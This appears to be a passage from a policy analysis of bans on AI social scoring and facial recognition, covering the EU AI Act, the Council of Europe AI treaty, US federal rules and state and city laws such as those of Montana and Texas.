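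France's family benefits agency, CNAF, scores recipients using hundreds of data points and investigates those with high scores, according to *EU Artificial Intelligence Regulation Should Ban Social Scoring* (2023), which Human Rights Watch published with EDRi and the French group La Quadrature du Net. La Quadrature obtained the code of older versions and found that low income and unemployment raised the score. Liberties reported that the system was still in use in January 2025. CNAF has a fairly good defense under the EU's ban, because income is relevant to entitlement to benefits and an investigation is milder than a cut in payments. Human Rights Watch wanted the law to forbid such systems outright.

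### A fraud score, one fact at a time

Suppose a city's machine-learning model scores everyone on welfare each month. It uses two years of declared income, payroll records and late forms, all lawfully collected to administer the benefit. People with the highest scores get a letter asking for documents. This is unfavorable treatment, but the data is relevant and the burden is small, so the ban doesn't apply. The system is probably high-risk, since that category includes AI that authorities use to decide on benefits or reclaim them. The city could argue that sending a letter isn't a decision about benefits. Even if it loses that argument, the high-risk rules don't apply until December 2027.

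The ban applies if the city adds the nationality of each recipient's spouse, because this closely matches one of the European Commission's examples of a forbidden practice.

Suppose instead that the city keeps the original data but cuts off benefits for three months whenever a high scorer has filed one form late. The data is still relevant, but the penalty is far out of proportion to a late form, so the ban applies here too.

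Postal codes are harder to judge. They come from a related context, because the city needs addresses to pay benefits, but they can also be proxies for ethnicity or poverty. Before the Commission published its guidelines, a coalition of 21 groups asked it, in AlgorithmWatch's *Upcoming Commission Guidelines on the AI Act Implementation*, to say that the ban covers such proxies. The Commission lists addresses among personal characteristics, which satisfies only the second condition. It remains unclear whether using them is justified, although discrimination law may forbid it anyway.

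It is also unclear whether the ban applies if a caseworker reviews every high score before the city cuts anyone's benefits. If she approves nearly all of them in a minute each, the decision still rests on the score, but if she investigates properly and often disagrees, the score's role may be too small for the ban to apply. In a separate submission to the Dutch authority, CAIDP argued that human intervention must be "active, informed, empowered, and accountable," which is a useful standard for telling these situations apart.

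Finally, the city could replace the model with a fixed checklist in which officials assign two points for a late form and five for a foreign spouse. The checklist probably wouldn't count as AI, so the AI Act wouldn't apply, even though it could harm the same people. AlgorithmWatch and its partners warned about this kind of evasion. Data protection and discrimination law would still apply.

### Would a broader ban catch too much?

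A welfare office with 30,000 recipients and staff for 1,000 checks has to choose whom to investigate. Random checks would mostly bother honest people and miss most of the fraud. Leaving the choice to officials' hunches could be worse, because prejudice is harder to find in a hunch than in a model. Journalists were able to measure the bias in Rotterdam because they could test the model. A ban on all risk scores would also threaten credit checks, which can help people without wealthy relatives to borrow.

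Human Rights Watch and its partners reply that procedural safeguards can't fix systems built on mass data collection and discriminatory profiling. Responses to the Dutch consultation give this some support. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks feedback on AI social scoring prohibition*, respondents cited research showing that people rely too much on scores even when the system is transparent. A score can also send investigators back to the same poor households year after year, whereas random checks spread the burden evenly.

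But Human Rights Watch goes further, arguing that any score that benefits one person disadvantages another, so the law should prohibit all social scoring by AI. By that reasoning, almost any way of setting priorities would be wrong, including deciding which patient a hospital treats first. The groups didn't apply this argument fully, because their proposal left credit scoring in the high-risk category. Amnesty International (2025) and two Dutch groups defined social scoring more broadly in their own submission to the Dutch authority, including risk profiling for creditworthiness.

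The case for a broader ban is convincing for scores that combine data from many parts of a person's life, as Rotterdam's did, but much weaker for software that compares declared income with payroll records. A rule listing the data an agency may use for each benefit would separate the two more predictably than the word "unrelated" does, and would be closer to the concrete criteria that CAIDP Europe requested.

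### Enforcement so far

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that no authority had announced any enforcement of the social scoring ban as of the first half of 2026. Authorities have had the power to enforce it only since August 2025, and many countries divide that power among several regulators. Ireland's bill, for example, would split the Act's prohibitions among the country's central bank, workplace and media regulators, and data protection commission, according to the Forum.

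Older laws have achieved more than the AI Act. In 2020 a Dutch court ruled that SyRI, a government system that combined records from many agencies to flag possible fraud, was unlawful. The Dutch data protection authority found that the tax office had no legal basis for its fraud register, and Poland abandoned a system for profiling the unemployed after the country's constitutional court ruled against it. For now, anyone challenging a welfare score would probably do better to start with data protection law than with the AI Act.

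## The Council of Europe treaty and United States law

The Council of Europe's AI treaty bans neither mass surveillance nor social scoring, although the committee that did the preparatory work for it had named both as candidates for a ban. The United States signed the treaty but has no federal ban on either practice. The closest American equivalents of the bans CAIDP seeks are in state and city law.

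### How the treaty lost its examples

The Council of Europe, whose court decided *Glukhin*, is a human rights organization of 46 countries, separate from the European Union. In 2019 the Council set up a committee, CAHAI, to study whether AI needed a treaty. CAIDP sent CAHAI a statement on legal standards on November 23, 2021, a week before the committee's final meeting.

CAIDP's page tracking the treaty, *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), includes comments that support CAHAI's draft and call for a binding agreement. It also quotes a much stronger view, apparently from a reply to a CAHAI survey, that police facial recognition "often requires mass surveillance of populations" and so conflicts by definition with privacy and freedom of assembly.

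CAHAI's legal working group had agreed to list criteria for systems that governments might ban, rather than concrete examples, according to a Council of Europe meeting report. But the committee's final paper, the Council of Europe's *Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence* (2022), gave two examples. One was biometric systems that identify or categorize people or infer their emotions, especially if they lead to mass surveillance. The other was social scoring that determines access to essential services.

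The paper said only that these uses "may require particular attention," and it allowed for legitimate exceptions. It said a government should consider a ban only if the risk was objectively unacceptable and no other feasible measure would reduce it equally well, and should be able to reverse the ban once the risk fell. This is closer to a moratorium than to a red line, because it assumes that better safeguards could make the use acceptable. A group of civil society organizations that had taken part said the recommendations "fall far short," according to ECNL's *Joint Statement on the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

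Another Council of Europe body, the committee for its data protection treaty, had already been more specific in guidelines on facial recognition issued in January 2021. The Michael Dukakis Institute's *Council of Europe proposes ban on facial recognition techniques* reported the guidelines alongside CAIDP's own findings. The committee said that governments should prohibit using the technology solely to determine someone's skin color, religion or ethnic origin, among other traits, unless the law provides safeguards against discrimination. That covers much of what CAIDP means by biometric categorization, but the guidelines are only advice.

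A new committee began negotiating the treaty in 2022. The following January, it excluded civil society groups, including CAIDP, from the drafting group. The United States had proposed this, according to Euractiv reporting cited in Biometric Update's *NGOs critical of biometrics technology excluded from process*. The groups could still comment on drafts, but they were no longer present when governments settled the wording.

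In December 2023, the negotiators were still choosing between three versions of a passage in the preamble, according to a Council of Europe draft. Two opposed misuse of AI in general terms, and the third condemned governments that use AI for repression, including through "arbitrary or unlawful surveillance." Much of the third version survived in the final preamble, but a preamble creates no duties of its own. A government that passes a law allowing crowd scanning will also say that its surveillance is lawful. The adopted treaty doesn't mention social scoring.

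### What Article 16 obliges a government to do

The Council of Europe (2024) opened the Framework Convention for signature in Vilnius that September. The only remnant of the proposed bans is Article 16(4), under which each party "shall assess the need for a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures" for uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

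Article 16(4) requires a government to assess the need for a ban only when the government itself considers a use incompatible with human rights. Suppose a country's police want to scan every face in its railway stations. If the government thinks this can be compatible with human rights, it doesn't have to consider a ban. If not, it must consider one, but it may decide that requiring a judge's approval is enough. The explanatory report that the Council of Europe (2024) published with the treaty confirms that each party decides both whether a use is incompatible and what measures are needed. It also repeats CAHAI's advice that governments should be able to lift a ban when the risk has fallen.

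The rest of Article 16 is firmer, requiring governments to have measures to identify, assess and reduce the risks of AI systems and to document the harm they do. A government that had recorded serious harm from crowd scanning would find it harder to defend doing nothing. The European members are still bound by the European Convention on Human Rights, under which Glukhin won his case. Unlike the new treaty, it gives a person wrongly tracked by police a court to go to.

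The European Data Protection Supervisor objected in March 2024 to the draft treaty's lack of clear prohibitions. In April the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of legislators from the member countries, considered a report by the Icelandic member Ævarsdóttir (2024) and proposed several amendments. According to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*, one amendment would have allowed bans on uses deemed incompatible with human rights. Karine Caunes, CAIDP Europe's executive director, urged the member governments to accept the Assembly's recommendations, but they adopted the treaty on May 17 without the amendments.

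### Companies, national security and ratification

CAIDP's own complaints were mainly about whom the treaty covers. According to the DARE network, a signatory, CAIDP had initiated an open letter on the subject with AlgorithmWatch, ECNL and the Council of Europe's conference of NGOs. In the letter, published by ECNL (2024), the signatories warned that excluding private companies would give those companies a "blank check" and argued that nothing justified a blanket exemption for national security.

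The negotiators compromised on how the treaty covers companies. The treaty applies directly to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each party chooses between applying the treaty's obligations and taking "other appropriate measures" consistent with its purpose. Vladislava Stoyanova, a legal scholar at Lund University, argues in her article *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that the setting in which governments negotiated the treaty affected how it covers public and private uses of AI.

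Parties need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security interests, though these activities must still comply with international law. The treaty does not cover national defense. CAIDP said it was "disappointed" that the text didn't fully cover private companies, whose systems it thought had the greatest impact. It also called the security and defense exemptions a concern.

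For mass surveillance, the security exemption probably matters more than the one for companies. Police and intelligence agencies run the largest systems, and a government can describe scanning a demonstration as protecting national security. In 2023 civil society groups had proposed either leaving national security out of the text or allowing it only as a reason for restrictions that passed the usual human-rights test. A government would have had to justify each restriction, whereas the adopted exemption lets it argue that the treaty's procedures don't apply.

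CAIDP nevertheless campaigns for countries to sign and ratify the treaty, and said in 2024 that it recognized "the significance of the outcome." There is a reasonable case for ratification. The treaty is binding, countries outside Europe can join, and each party must set up independent oversight. The parties will also meet regularly, and the Parliamentary Assembly expects their interpretation of the treaty to develop over time. They can improve an imperfect treaty this way once it is in force, whereas replacing a rejected one would probably take years.

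Ten parties signed the treaty on the first day, September 5, 2024, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and the European Union. Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine signed in 2025. The treaty enters into force at least three months after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe members. By November 2025, no signatory had ratified it.

Ratification by the European Union would add little to its existing bans. The European Commission's 2025 proposal would have the EU implement the treaty only through the AI Act and other EU law (EU Monitor, *Legal provisions of COM(2025)265*, 2025). The treaty could change more in countries without a law like the AI Act, such as the United Kingdom, but they could also ratify it without banning anything. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemptions for companies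 and national security to limit the treaty's effect.

### What Hickok asked Congress for

When Hickok testified before a House subcommittee on March 8, 2023, she had an opportunity to ask for a ban. The day before, Senator Ed Markey and other Democrats had reintroduced a bill to stop federal agencies from using facial recognition until Congress expressly authorized it. Hickok's written testimony did not mention the bill. It listed "innocent people being arrested due to facial recognition" as one example of harm, along with others involving hiring software and health algorithms.

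She asked Congress to hold more hearings and to listen to people whom facial recognition had falsely identified. She wanted the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies, to issue its overdue rules on their use of AI. She also asked for legislation to make algorithms more transparent and less biased, and said that Representative Ted Lieu's proposal for an agency to study these problems would be a good start.

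The House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's transcript, *Advances in AI* (2023), records a more direct question from one member, Jimmy Gomez. He recalled a test in which software had matched about 28 members of Congress with people who had committed crimes, and asked what Congress could do about racial bias and how it could protect civil liberties. Hickok answered that systems affecting people's rights should be accountable, transparent and replicable from the design stage. She worried that one system's mistake would become another system's input and shut people out of jobs, credit and housing.

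Gomez then asked whether it was too late for guardrails. "It is not at all," Hickok replied, because people and lawmakers still held the power. In her other answer, to Stephen Lynch on education and research, she said she wanted the government to build its own research capacity and that the country needed lawyers, sociologists and ethicists who understood AI.

None of this amounts to a red line, but that does not show that Hickok opposed one. The hearing was mostly about ChatGPT, competition with China and jobs, and witnesses had five minutes for their opening statements. Still, her answer to Gomez was about biased and opaque systems and did not address accurate surveillance.

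CAIDP's other work in Washington at the time was similar. In 2022 it supported the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which says that people should be free from "unchecked surveillance" and that testing may show a system shouldn't be used. The Blueprint was advice and banned nothing. Five days before Hickok testified, CAIDP (2023) urged a federal advisory committee to help carry out President Biden's AI agenda. It also complained that nobody had appointed the committee's law enforcement subcommittee, which Congress had required and whose subjects included government use of facial recognition.

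The organization later asked for more. In 2024 it took part in a "shadow report" that civil society groups wrote in response to the Senate's plans for AI. Because the report was a joint document, it is weaker evidence of CAIDP's own position than the statements CAIDP wrote alone. In 2025 CAIDP recommended prohibiting AI systems that undermine human rights, but did not specify which systems the prohibition would cover.

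### Federal rules and immigration enforcement

In March 2024, OMB issued the rules that Hickok had asked for. It presumed that many uses of AI, including biometric identification by law enforcement, affected people's rights. An agency had to assess the likely effects of such a system, test it in realistic conditions, look for discrimination and monitor the results. If it couldn't meet the requirements by December 2024, it generally had to stop using the system unless it obtained an extension or a waiver.

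This is much closer to Hickok and Hu's purchasing steps than to a ban. The assessment can end in a "no go" decision, but an agency that completes the required work may scan faces. Data & Society (2023), a research institute, had told OMB that its draft left out practices on data privacy and explanation. The final rules did ask agencies that buy biometric systems to consider whether the vendor had collected the data without consent, according to Biometric Update's *White House AI policy a seismic policy shift for biometrics developers*.

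The Trump administration replaced these rules in April 2025. The new rules have a single category of "high-impact" AI, which still includes many police uses of biometrics. They still require testing, impact assessments and human oversight, but drop the specific duties to look for discrimination and to let people opt out where practicable. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply and must stop using high-impact systems that don't, though they can still obtain waivers.

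Immigration enforcement shows how much this leaves to the agencies. The Department of Homeland Security's 2024 inventory listed 18 rights-impacting uses of facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Rights groups urge US executive branch to keep govt agency AI inventory*. In 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) began using Mobile Fortify, a phone app that officers use to photograph people's faces on the street and search government databases for a match. According to an internal document obtained by the news site 404 Media, people could not refuse a scan, and the government would keep the photos for 15 years, even those of citizens.

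Representative Bennie Thompson said that ICE had told his staff an officer could treat a match as definitive and disregard a birth certificate. That practice would repeat the mistake that put Randal Reid in jail, which was trusting a software match over better evidence. Illinois and Chicago alleged in a January 2026 lawsuit that officers had used the app more than 100,000 times. The department's inventory that month listed the app as high-impact and already in use, although ICE had not finished its impact assessment.

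Whether the ban CAIDP campaigns for would cover the app depends on how "mass" is defined, as it does with searches of recorded footage. An officer scans one person at a time, often with that person's knowledge. But the person hasn't consented, and 100,000 street scans look more like mass identification than like unlocking a phone. A ban aimed only at cameras that scan crowds would not cover these scans.

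Markey's bill would have covered it, since the bill applied to all federal use of facial recognition that Congress had not expressly authorized. It would also have withheld certain grants from states and cities without similar limits. Its sponsors introduced versions in 2020, 2021 and 2023, but none reached a vote in either chamber. The bill was technically a moratorium, because Congress could have lifted the ban by passing a law that set out who could use the technology and how.

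### State and city bans

In 2019, San Francisco became the first American city to ban its own agencies from using facial recognition. States and other cities have since adopted very different rules.

| Place | Main limit | How close it comes to CAIDP's demand |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco (2019) | City agencies, including the police, may not use facial recognition | A near-total ban, but only on the city government |
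| Portland, Oregon (2020) | City agencies may not use it, nor may businesses in places open to the public | The closest, because it also covers shops |
| Washington State (2020) | Agencies generally need a warrant or court order for live identification or persistent tracking, except in emergencies | Regulation, similar to the AI Act's rule for police |
| Montana (2023) | Agencies may not use continuous facial surveillance, and police generally need a warrant to search for a face | A ban on crowd scanning and a safeguard for recorded images |
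| Maryland (2024) | Police may search only for listed crimes, and a match alone cannot justify an arrest | Regulation aimed at wrongful arrests |

Montana's approach fits the evidence best. It forbids the permanent network, where the case for a ban is strongest, and lets police look for one suspect if a judge approves. Maryland's rule addresses cases like Reid's more directly.

Local rules are also easy to get around. New Orleans banned police facial recognition in 2020 and loosened the ban in 2022 to allow searches for suspects in violent crimes. *The Washington Post* reported in 2025 that officers had been receiving live alerts from a network of more than 200 cameras run privately rather than by the police. The police chief had paused the alerts that April.

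### Texas and social scoring

Texas adopted the American rule most like the EU's ban on social scoring. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 1, 2026, forbids state and local agencies from using AI that rates people on their behavior or personal characteristics with the intent to give them a social score. The ban applies if the score leads, or may lead, to the kinds of unfair treatment that the EU's ban covers. Unlike the EU's ban, it also applies if the score may violate a right under the constitution or other law.

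The Texas law is narrower than the EU's because it doesn't apply to companies and it requires intent. A Texas city that scored welfare recipients partly on a spouse's nationality could argue that it meant to estimate fraud, not to assign a social score. The law also covers any "similar categorical estimation," which might defeat that argument, but the EU's ban doesn't require a claimant to prove intent.

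The Texas rule on biometric identification is much weaker than it first appears. It forbids agencies to use AI to identify a particular person from biometric data, or from images gathered from public sources, without consent, but only if gathering the material would violate a right the person already has under state or federal law. The definition of biometric data also excludes data generated from photographs and video, which facial recognition normally uses. Police who may lawfully film a street can therefore argue that the law doesn't stop them from identifying the people on it.

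Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, and only after giving the violator 60 days to fix the problem. A person an agency has scored or scanned can complain but can't sue under the law.

### The dispute over preemption

Federal law can override, or preempt, state law. On May 13, 2025, CAIDP wrote to the National Association of Attorneys General opposing preemption of state AI regulation and enforcement. That week a House committee was considering a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state and local AI laws. The House passed the moratorium as part of a budget bill, but on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

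Supporters of preemption argue that developers can't reasonably follow 50 sets of rules and that small companies would suffer most. This argument is fair for rules on how companies design and test AI models, but much weaker for limits on police surveillance, because a vendor doesn't have to redesign anything when San Francisco declines to use its product. CAIDP's position is also easier to defend while Congress has no comparable protections to replace the state laws.

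President Trump renewed the effort in December 2025 with an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and his advisers to draft preemption legislation. Under the order, the draft should not preempt state rules on how state governments buy and use AI. Montana's limits on police and Texas's ban on government scoring would probably survive under that exception. Preemption would be more likely to reach Portland's rule for businesses and a 2008 Illinois law that lets people sue companies for collecting their faceprints without consent.

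CAIDP downgraded the United States in its 2026 Index. Even if the states win the dispute over preemption, their laws generally can't restrict how federal officers do their jobs. San Francisco, for example, can't stop an ICE officer from using Mobile Fortify on its streets, even though it can keep its own police from using facial recognition.
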